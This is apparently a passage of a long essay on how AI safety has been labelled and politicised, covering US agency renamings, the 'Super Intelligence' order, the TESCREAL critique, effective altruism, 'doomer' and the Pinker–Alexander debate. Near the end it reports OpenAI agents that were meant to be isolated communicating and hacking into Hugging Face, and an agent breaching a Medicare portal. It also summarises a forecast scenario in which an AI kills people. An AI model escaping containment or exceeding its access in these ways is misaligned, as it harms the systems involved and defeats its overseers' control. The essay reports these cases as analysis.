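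NIST also ran an AI Safety Consortium of companies, universities and other groups, and in May 2026 it took "safety" out of that name too. The agency now emphasizes "AI innovation and adoption", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). But the six task groups listed in FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* include groups on risks and impacts, chemical and biological security, and the bias and limitations of generative tools. The Americans thus kept a group on bias, a subject the British had dropped. It is hard to say how much else changed, because NIST had published almost nothing about the consortium's meetings or results.

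That June, Trump signed an order that expanded government scrutiny of new models as a security measure. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by attacking burdensome regulation, then concedes that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. Under the voluntary scheme that followed, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's cybersecurity agency and the Treasury would develop a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, and the NSA would use it to evaluate new ones. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration was rebuilding what it had hastily torn down, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. The order changed policy more than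 either institute's renaming did, though it renamed no agency.

### How "safety" came to sound left-wing

Lutnick's complaint about censorship makes little sense as a description of tests for bioweapons, but more sense given what "safety" already meant in American politics. At social media companies, "trust and safety" teams remove hate speech and misinformation, and many Republicans regard this as censorship of conservatives. Chatbot companies then used "safety" for training that taught models to refuse offensive jokes as well as bomb recipes. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI combined testing for dangerous capabilities with measures against discrimination.

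As The National reports, the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal that order because it imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology, and to support AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". In 2025 the administration announced that companies with federal contracts would have to supply models that "prioritize truthfulness and ideological neutrality". Mother Jones, a left-leaning magazine, describes this as a demand that models match the administration's views on climate change, transgender identity and diversity programs.

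The argument is partly reasonable. A company that trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests is deciding what millions of people can get from it, and some of those decisions are political. The same objection applies to a government that sets ideological conditions for the models it buys, whichever party is in power, but not to testing whether a model can help someone make nerve gas.

By September 2026, people making the connection talked less about rules and more about the character of those who wanted them. After Dario Amodei called for slower development, the *New York Post* warned readers about effective altruism, describing it as a "group of woke elitists" who believed in open borders and genderless pronouns. The activist Christopher Rufo joked that no regulatory body with a "they/them" on it would make good decisions. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said on Fox News that effective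 altruists were funding a coordinated campaign to scare people, which would benefit established companies. The *Post* also ran a story about the romantic life of Nate Soares of MIRI. *Mother Jones*, itself scathing about effective altruism, objected that the story barely discussed his work.

Michael at least made a claim that someone could check by tracing the funding. The rest is guilt by association, and it links the wrong people. The researchers who come closest to the usual meaning of "woke" work in AI ethics, and many of them are among the sharpest critics of people like Soares.

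The word "safety" still seems to appeal to people outside politics. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models.

### "Super Intelligence"

Trump, who had been calling the danger from AI a hoax, polled his followers on a better name for the technology before he chose one. Accounts of the polling differ. Mother Jones describes a poll on X and quotes Trump proposing "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence. TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* describes one on Truth Social, in which 65% of more than 50,000 respondents preferred "super" to "superior". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump told the United Nations on September 22 that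 the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later he signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The official reason is that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence, so the old name understates what they can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order in full, attributes the change to a wish to improve public opinion of AI. It cites a poll in which 71% wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data center in their community. Tom's Hardware objects that a new name addresses none of the concerns behind such figures.

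Researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people in virtually every field. The order uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that US law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor quoted by TechCentral.ie, doubted that it would catch on unless technology leaders adopted it. One such leader, Elon Musk, agreed to rename his AI business SpaceXSI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

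The confusion could matter in legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, but as the executive branch uses the word, such a ban would also cover spam filters. The word is now harder for Trump's opponents to use, though there is no evidence that he intended this.

The order had very little legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order changes no statute, places no obligation on companies and has no penalty. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. On October 8 Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he didn't name a punishment.

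Agencies had to do some work to comply. NIST updated its old topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal documents and recordings to show that NASA hurried to change its communications and digital systems, which concerned some employees. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies had mostly complied by December, but inconsistently. A State Department page introduced its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near actual superintelligence.

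The new policy was in a separate document, a voluntary accord on frontier models that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on the day of the order. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditors, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The controls are supposed to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways and, according to Arnold & Porter's summary, to monitor the models' "alignment".

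## Labels that trace the research to an ideology

Critics on the left trace both the race to build very powerful AI and the fear of it to one set of beliefs, which they call TESCREAL. The Pentagon official Emil Michael later gave a crude version of this argument when he blamed effective altruists for the warnings about AI.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the case in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while the two were working on the paper. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, Torres recalls that early drafts were practically unreadable because of words like "singularitarianism". Whenever the two mentioned Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who founded FHI, they had to list the movements he had joined or shaped. With the acronym, they could call him a "TESCREAList" and continue the argument.

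Torres used to belong to these movements. They told the writer R. U. Sirius that they began as a critic of transhumanism and then became a sort of transhumanist. They were also a longtermist for years. At a 2023 Truthdig event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, they gave three reasons for leaving: they had started reading scholars who weren't white men, they found the philosophical arguments weaker than they had hoped, and they had learned how often utopian movements turned violent.

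The letters stand for:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves radically, for instance by living indefinitely, until some of them become "posthuman".
- **Extropianism:** a libertarian form of transhumanism, and the first to have its own organization, which Max More co-founded in the late 1980s.
- **Singularitarianism:** AI that improves itself will soon far surpass people and cause an abrupt break in history, the Singularity.
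- **Cosmism:** posthumans should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Gebru and Torres mean the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, not its nineteenth-century Russian namesake.
- **Rationalism:** the movement around LessWrong, many of whose members concluded that AI was among the most important problems in the world.
- **Effective altruism:** doing the most good, by evidence and calculation.
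- **Longtermism:** giving priority to the long-run future, when, by Bostrom's estimate, the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people.

### The argument of the paper

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by influencing who has children. California pursued this from 1909 to 1979 by forcibly sterilizing people it considered unfit. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper, traces eugenics from there to Julian Huxley, who wrote about "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Huxley hoped that humanity could transcend itself by controlling heredity. Gebru and Torres call the older movement first-wave eugenics. In the second wave, people hoped to produce "improvements" within one generation through technologies such as genetic engineering.

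Particular people provide the connection to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and got the term from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. DeepMind's founders got an early investment from Peter Thiel after the 2010 Singularity Summit, which Thiel had started with Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to Gebru, Elon Musk and others then founded OpenAI because they were alarmed that Google had bought DeepMind, and some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic because OpenAI wasn't "effective altruist enough" for them.

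Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the paper section by section. Put as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six ideologies grew out of it or have close ties to it.
2. The communities around these ideologies still share members, money and a vision of the future, and the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists are pervasive in them.
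3. These ideologies drive the race to build AGI, though not everyone working on AGI believes in them.
4. Nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose, so the race produces unsafe systems, which do the most damage to marginalized people.
5. Talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as safety organizations while they build such systems and avoid responsibility for the harm.
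6. So the race to AGI is a vehicle for eugenic ideals, and researchers should build systems with well-defined uses instead.

Premises 1 to 3 are historical claims that certain people and ideas are linked. Premises 4 and 5 are criticisms of what AI companies do now. People who use the label often go on to conclude that research on existential risk is tainted by its origins.

The premise about testing doesn't depend on the history, because a machine that people can use for anything would be hard to test no matter who had started the race to AGI. In 2022 Meta advertised Galactica as a model that could summarize papers, solve math problems and more, then withdrew the public demo after three days because users were getting authoritative-sounding nonsense. Today's models are much better, but their developers still can't test every use. They can test for particular dangers, such as help with bioweapons,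 and that is a large part of what safety researchers do. On testing, Gebru and Torres agree with the people they criticize more than the label suggests.

### How good the history is

Most of the links among the seven ideologies are real. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement, and an Extropian coined the word "singularitarian". Yudkowsky's institute employed Goertzel. Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, had earlier written a defense of transhumanism with Bostrom. Torres says the astrophysicist Adam Becker reached much the same view, which he calls the "ideology of technological salvation", before coming across their work.

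Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* attacks the label but accepts part of the argument behind it. It says that Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen disagree about nearly everything to do with AI policy but share assumptions that most people would find strange. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that the future will get very odd very soon, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be the first thing a medieval peasant noticed. Knowing about these assumptions would help an outsider who reads their arguments about AI.

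The evidence of racism is ugly but narrower than "pervasive" implies. Torres found a 1996 email in which Bostrom, then a graduate student, made racist claims about intelligence, for which he apologized in 2023. Members of the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and some worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. Several leading longtermists have cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that took points away from a candidate with an IQ of 100. These cases show a problem among some prominent people, but not how common such attitudes are among the thousands who came later, or whether they are more common among them than in the rest of the technology industry.

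The charge also depends on what counts as eugenics. Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" because it aims to go beyond the human species, not just perfect it. A defender of voluntary enhancement can reply that California's program was monstrous because it was coercive. Torres expects a supposedly voluntary program to restrict freedom in practice. That prediction may be right, but transhumanism's intellectual ancestry is not evidence for or against it.

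Torres is least convincing on how many people hold these beliefs. They write that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, though many don't use the word. A reader of the same essay guessed 5 to 10% of adults there, and neither cites a survey. Torres also challenges "deniers", naming the philosopher Seth Lazar as one, to explain the race to AGI without mentioning all seven ideologies. But a person can be essential to a history even if some of his beliefs are not. Goertzel matters because he popularized the idea of AGI. His *Cosmist Manifesto* came out three years after the book on AGI, and it is hard to see what would have changed if he had never written it.

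### Whether the bundle holds together

A common objection is that many people accept one of these ideologies and reject others. Brennan says it isn't unusual for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist, and complains that Torres writes as if anyone who believes one of the seven ideas believes them all. Torres denies having claimed this. They count someone as a TESCREAList only if that person has a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species, which excludes some effective altruists. Torres says Gebru's interpretation may differ.

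This makes the label much more precise, but it also means that belonging to most of the groups named in the acronym doesn't show that the label applies to someone. Torres uses the term both for the ideologies that explain the race to AGI and for the people who want posthumans. These don't always coincide, since a donor who has never thought about posthumans may have helped start an AI company, and a transhumanist may have had no influence on AI. A reader suggested calling the second group "posthumanists". Torres replied that the word already has a different meaning in academic writing, but agreed that "TESCREAL" is strange and needs explaining.

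A related objection is that the label groups people who want to build superintelligence with people who want to stop it. Torres responds by comparing Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism who posts as Beff Jezos. Verdon wants superintelligence as soon as possible and, on Torres's account, wouldn't mind if it replaced us. Yudkowsky wants all such projects shut down now, but would like superintelligence to be built once somebody knows how to give it human values. Torres thinks both men hope for a posthuman civilization spread across the galaxies and differ only over whether it must share our values. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes Torres making a similar judgment, that effective altruism and effective accelerationism have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

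Yudkowsky and Verdon have similar views about what the universe should look like in a million years, but nearly opposite views about what governments should do in 2027. Verdon wants superintelligence built immediately, and Yudkowsky wants it banned. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On policy, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than Verdon is.

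The label also has critics on the left. James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, and were still arguing against the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). They share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of Silicon Valley's elites, but they say that each of the seven philosophies has had a progressive wing, which the acronym hides, and that condemning all of them makes it harder for the left to think about new technology. Their point about the history is good, but "conspiracy theory" is unfair, because nearly all the links that Gebru and Torres describe are public and nothing in their argument requires a secret plan.

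Hardly anyone accepts the name. Andreessen did for a while in 2023. Torres's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* quotes his Twitter profile from that time: "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList." He later removed it. Torres admits there is some truth in calling the word a term of abuse, because they and Gebru introduced it for people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous. They add that the label can be true of someone who dislikes it, to which a reader replied that the same can be said of any slur.

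### The argument from origins

Even if the whole history is correct, it doesn't follow that the warnings about AI are false or the research worthless. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and researchers who use correlations to detect racial bias in hiring tools aren't continuing his eugenics. Bristow and colleagues report this kind of reply from people inside and outside the safety field, who say that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the advocates of prevention believe.

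Arguments from origins are also easy to use against the people who make them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on an effective altruism forum, traces Gebru and Torres's rhetoric to twentieth-century theological disputes about whether people can bring about a perfect age on Earth. Even if that genealogy is right, it doesn't refute them, just as theirs doesn't refute Yudkowsky. Brennan makes a similar mistake by spending much of the essay on Torres's call to halt technological innovation. Halting innovation could be a terrible idea, but that wouldn't make the history less accurate.

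A better reply from defenders of the label is that a field's origins shape its priorities, even if they don't settle what is true. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro draw on Gebru and Torres to argue that the field's neglect of anti-Blackness is no accident, given its intellectual roots. They point to AI companies' safety frameworks, which concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control. They found only two exceptions: NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

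That pattern could arise because the founders' beliefs determined what counts as a danger, but there are other possible explanations. Companies may put mass-casualty weapons first because they could kill many people, or leave out discrimination because other laws and departments deal with it. Meta is a useful test because it has no roots in these movements and its chief AI scientist for years was the skeptic Yann LeCun. Its framework also concentrates on weapons and hacking.

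Beliefs influence research priorities more directly through funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that people who think unaligned superintelligence could wipe out humanity conclude that preventing it is more urgent than anything else, and that this belief shows in how resources are allocated. That is unsurprising, since a donor who expects extinction will pay for different research from one who expects biased software, and young researchers will notice which work has funding.

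Brennan argues that longtermism has less to do with concern about AI than Torres thinks. If AI might kill everyone within 30 years, people alive today have enough reason to worry, even without considering future generations. Longtermism on its own would also favor some of Torres's causes. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan thinks a longtermist who saw no larger risks should seriously consider a temporary ban on airplanes. Longtermists spend more on AI because they think it is more dangerous. The disagreement is therefore mostly about facts, which can't be settled by tracing researchers' professional ties.

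This seems right about the argument for worrying, but less clearly right about how the field grew. Gebru recalls hearing, more than ten years before the Truthdig event, that even a minuscule chance of hostile superintelligence deserved priority because of all the future people at stake. The danger looked remote then, and some early donors and researchers may well have needed that argument. So it's reasonable to say that longtermism helps explain why the field existed before there was much AI to worry about, and to ask what its funders overlook. But longtermism's influence isn't a good reason to reject a finding. If an experiment shows that a model deceives its users, other researchers can repeat it, including those who think longtermism is absurd.

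### "Effective altruist"

"Effective altruist" is older than "TESCREAL" and more useful, because a movement uses the name for itself. The label fits an AI safety worker who belongs to that movement or chose the work by its principles. Evidence that the movement funded someone's work is easier to find than evidence of membership or motive.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding. Most of it came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who all had ties to effective altruism or the rationalists. Bankman-Fried's companies put in $500 million. Gebru cites this funding as a sign of the movement's power, which is fair for Anthropic's first years. But the money for Anthropic was invested, not donated, and the company has since raised far more from companies not associated with effective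 altruism, such as Amazon and Google.

Tracing funding can also suggest links that don't exist. Globaia's list of funding puts $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

Careers are better evidence of the field's ties to effective altruism. 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organization, recommended technical AI safety research and AI governance as top career paths for years, and has since made AI its main focus. Many people entered the field on its advice. Torres counts Dario Amodei as an early effective altruist.

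People in the field increasingly avoid the name "effective altruism". Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the terminology and thought it a bit outdated. Some local effective altruism groups have switched to neutral names or become AI safety groups, and many former members now say only that they work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, which mentions neither philanthropy nor altruism, though its old name didn't include "effective altruism" either.

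Researchers can have respectable reasons to stop calling themselves effective altruists. Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged the movement's reputation, and a researcher who wants to work with Republicans, trade unions or the Pentagon gains little by announcing a philosophy first. Some people have also changed their minds, or always cared about AI and never about the movement's other causes, such as malaria and chicken welfare. But it is fair for journalists to ask about old ties. If someone took the movement's career advice, its grants and its view of what matters most, readers learn very little about their influences from the fact that they no longer use its name.

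Some effective altruists dislike the trend for a different reason. They worry that people who stop asking which problem matters most will come to treat work on AI as good in itself and drift toward whatever is prestigious. An introductory course on AI safety may begin with copyright and discrimination to attract talented people, and some of them finish it without realizing that anyone is worried about extinction. These critics want to keep the label because it reminds people why they started working on AI.

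### Four cases

Geoffrey Hinton fits neither label. Gebru says he hadn't been in the bundle, and Torres remembers longtermists struggling for years to make people like him take superintelligence seriously. Gebru attributes his change of mind partly to his connection to Ilya Sutskever, a former student who co-founded OpenAI. But Hinton regards the prospect of digital intelligence replacing us as a threat, which is close to the opposite of wanting a posthuman successor, as Torres's test requires.

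**Yoshua Bengio** is a similar case, and Gebru's account of him shows a weakness in the label. She knew him when he had no interest in existential risk, and says that he talked to Max Tegmark and was suddenly in "full-blown Doomer mode". She approvingly quotes the view of Kyunghyun Cho, once a postdoctoral researcher with Bengio, that ideologies like effective altruism drive the whole story about existential risk. Tegmark may well have persuaded Bengio. But if anyone persuaded by the warnings counts as part of the bundle, then nobody outside it can agree with them, and the fact that believers belong to it is not evidence of anything.

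**An academic with a grant** is harder to judge from outside. Imagine a computer scientist who studies how language models represent facts. She applies to Coefficient Giving because it pays for such work, gives nothing to its other causes and has never read LessWrong. Taking the grant doesn't make her an effective altruist. She isn't a TESCREAList either, unless she wants posthumans to exist. Her funding still deserves a mention in her papers, because it may have affected which question she chose and could make her slow to criticize the funder.

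**Guillaume Verdon** is not an effective altruist, and his movement chose its name partly to mock effective altruism. But he fits "TESCREAL" better than any of the others, so well that Gebru and Torres talked at the Truthdig event about adding his movement to the acronym. He also opposes any slowdown. The label therefore describes a leading opponent of AI safety much more accurately than it describes Hinton or Bengio, the most famous scientists now calling for work on AI safety.

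## "Doomer", and the claim that AI danger is a hoax

Gebru said that Bengio had gone into "full-blown Doomer mode", using a word that people online had applied to pessimists since the mid-2000s. On forums about "peak oil", doomers were the members who expected oil production to fall and industrial civilization to collapse with it, and some of them called themselves doomers. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the Doomer into a cartoon character, a young man in a black hat who smokes and has given up on the world. People worried about the climate also used "doomer" for those who thought it was too late to do anything.

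By 2023, accelerationists were using "doomer" for people who feared AI. The meaning had shifted, because climate doomers have typically given up, while most people called AI doomers are demanding action. Some of the old associations remain. The writer Andrew Doyle, listing warnings from Hinton and others, thinks it is all too easy to dismiss them as "doom-mongering" like that of Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who predicted that humans would be extinct by 2026.

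Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* treats "AI Doomers" as a coalition. He says most of them first called themselves AI safety advocates, then lost that name to groups with concerns smaller than extinction, which is close to Krueger's account. He thinks the only policy they mostly agree on is slowing AI down to buy time. Several readers in the essay's LessWrong discussion disliked this description. One objected to the idea of a single doomer movement, and another said that most AI policy groups are working on things like transparency, safety research and the groundwork for international agreements, not toward a pause.

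### Three meanings

In the narrowest sense, a doomer is someone who is nearly certain that AI will cause a catastrophe. A broader sense includes anyone who thinks there is a substantial chance of one. The broadest sense includes anyone who wants governments to regulate AI or companies to slow down, however likely they think a catastrophe is.

These senses are easier to understand when applied to people whose views are known. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog popular with rationalists. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, according to *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) by Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and one of Alexander's best-known opponents. The journalist Robert Wright appeared on *AI Dystopia Is Just 8 Years Away*, an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. Shapira sums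 up Wright's view there as 19-to-1 odds that humanity survives, or a 5% chance that it doesn't.

| | Stated chance of catastrophe | Nearly certain | 10% or more | Wants regulation or a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Close to 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liron Shapira | About 50% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scott Alexander | 20 to 33% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Roughly 10 to 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
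| Robert Wright | About 5% | No | No | Yes |
| Steven Pinker | No figure, but calls most of the scenarios preposterous | No | No | Yes |

Only Yudkowsky is a doomer in the narrowest sense. The broadest sense doesn't distinguish the two sides, because it covers all six, including Pinker, who has argued against doomers for years.

The middle sense is the most defensible, but it covers a lot of people. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median respondent gave a 5 to 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, depending on how the question was worded. The average was between 15 and 20%. The typical AI researcher is therefore at or just below a 10% threshold. Small differences in definition can also change who counts. Wright, for example, thinks AI will probably produce a dystopia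 within eight years on the current path, but notes that things can go horribly without everyone dying.

Someone can also think catastrophe is very unlikely and still want strict rules, because even a small chance of very many deaths is a reason to regulate AI. One of Landau-Taylor's readers quoted a median estimate of 2.1%, from forecasters with good track records, for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. With about 8 billion people alive, that means at least 16 million expected deaths.

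People use "doomer" in different senses, which can mislead listeners. A speaker can call someone a doomer for supporting outside audits and leave the audience to imagine a person who is sure the world is ending.

### People who use the word for themselves, and people who refuse it

Shapira has embraced the label "doomer". He asks guests for their p(doom) and welcomes listeners aboard the "Doom Train". Adopting the insult makes it harder for opponents to use and makes his views clear, but it also confirms the suspicions of people who already associate the word with cranks.

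Some people treat "doomer" as an identity they can leave. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* followed what its blogger called a "coming-out post", in which he announced that he was no longer an AI doomer and which got hundreds of responses. Alexander treats being a doomer as a matter of degree. His higher estimate, one in three, comes from a post explaining why he is less of a doomer than some other people. His readers may consider that figure moderate, but it would alarm almost anyone else.

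Others worry about AI, and about what governments do with it, but reject the label "doomer". In his essay *2023*, subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer", the policy writer Dean Ball describes years of thinking about how hard alignment is and whether AI will break the American constitutional order.

"Doomer" is still mainly an insult. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the kill switch for the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, called doomers stupid, said he had better things to do than debate how to stop an "imaginary god machine", and blocked Shapira on X. Shapira responded in *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers …* by counting Hutchins among the "AI doom denialists". That label is no better, because it suggests that the question is as settled as the link between smoking and cancer, when estimates from people who study AI risk differ by more than a factor of ten.

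The word also makes it easy to blame a whole group for what one person did. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The attacker had posted about 30 messages on PauseAI's online chat server, and critics accused doomers in general of calling for violence. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI, debated this with the investor Steven Balik, who called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" for mentioning airstrikes in a 2023 article. Yudkowsky was writing about what governments should be willing to do to enforce an international ban, which is an extreme proposal but not a call for private citizens to attack executives. It is fair to ask whether Yudkowsky's frightening rhetoric could push an unstable person toward violence, but that question has little bearing on Wright or on the thousands of researchers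 who answered a survey.

### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker has tried to separate AI safety, which he supports, from AI doom, which he rejects. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who discuss AI as an existential threat start with a couple of assumptions, then build a long chain of reasoning by adding one dubious assumption after another.

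The mathematical point here is a good one. If a scenario requires five independent things to happen, each with a probability of 70%, the chance of all five is only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, even though each step is likely. This is a strong reply to anyone who is nearly certain of one particular story, but a much weaker one to Alexander, whose lower estimate is 20%. The 17% also covers only one route to disaster, and any other routes would add to it.

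On September 20, 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" often enough, and challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, writing in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs. He stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doomer scenarios, starting with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips because its makers gave it that goal. But he said he had never called Alexander names, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

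The rest of his position is less dismissive than the word "preposterous" suggests. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents seriously. He thinks they call for careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, and that stories about the end of the world don't help. He also thinks the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate, and assumes an AI that pursues one goal and ignores everything else.

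Korman (2026) makes a similar but stronger case in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, he argued that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that AI companies are making it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god".

Alexander replied to Pinker with his own open letter, which addressed four of Pinker's arguments. The first was that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity, which they extrapolate from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his case requires only that this trend continue. He cited a study in which one underlying factor explained about 80% of the variance in AI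 models' benchmark scores. (Ren and colleagues' capability score similarly accounted for about 71%.) He also cited a 2017 joke paper which "proves" that machines can never be larger than humans because some things are long and thin while others are short and wide, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

Alexander clearly wins this part of the argument, partly because of Pinker's record. In 2022 the two argued over whether larger models would stop failing at problems like adding one trophy to two. Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 could soon do such sums. However, a single factor in test scores has no bearing on Pinker's other point, that even a very intelligent system has to wait for experiments. This part of the argument is also only about what AI will be able to do. Alexander's argument for extinction risk also requires that AI systems have goals that conflict with human survival,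 and that people be unable to stop them.

Later parts of the exchange dealt with those steps. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical summary, recounts that Pinker sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of these themselves. Pinker calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". That fairly describes many people's p(doom), including Christiano's, which he admits might change from one day to the next. But the lack of a reliable number doesn't show that the probability is low, and "preposterous" also expresses a feeling about probability.

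In November, Pinker published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, billed in its subtitle as an explanation of "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". It opens with a scene from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people are in its way. A scenario this detailed is easy to criticize because each detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. But readers can reject the scenario's date, its factories on the icecaps and its chemical spray without ruling out most of what worries Alexander.

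Pinker's distinction works well for forecasts but less well for research, because the same project can serve both purposes. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found ways to communicate and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Singal notes that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. Building a better enclosure for such agents addresses both one of the risks Pinker takes seriously and the first step of the scenario he mocks.

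The two men disagree about policy. Alexander wants limits on computing power and an international agreement to slow AI development, while Pinker prefers liability and oversight. But Robbins is right that both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, so "doomer" poorly describes their disagreement.

### September 2026

By the time Alexander issued his challenge, the word had spread far beyond this circle. On September 7 or 8 (accounts differ), Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he added that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment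 science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. On September 9, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

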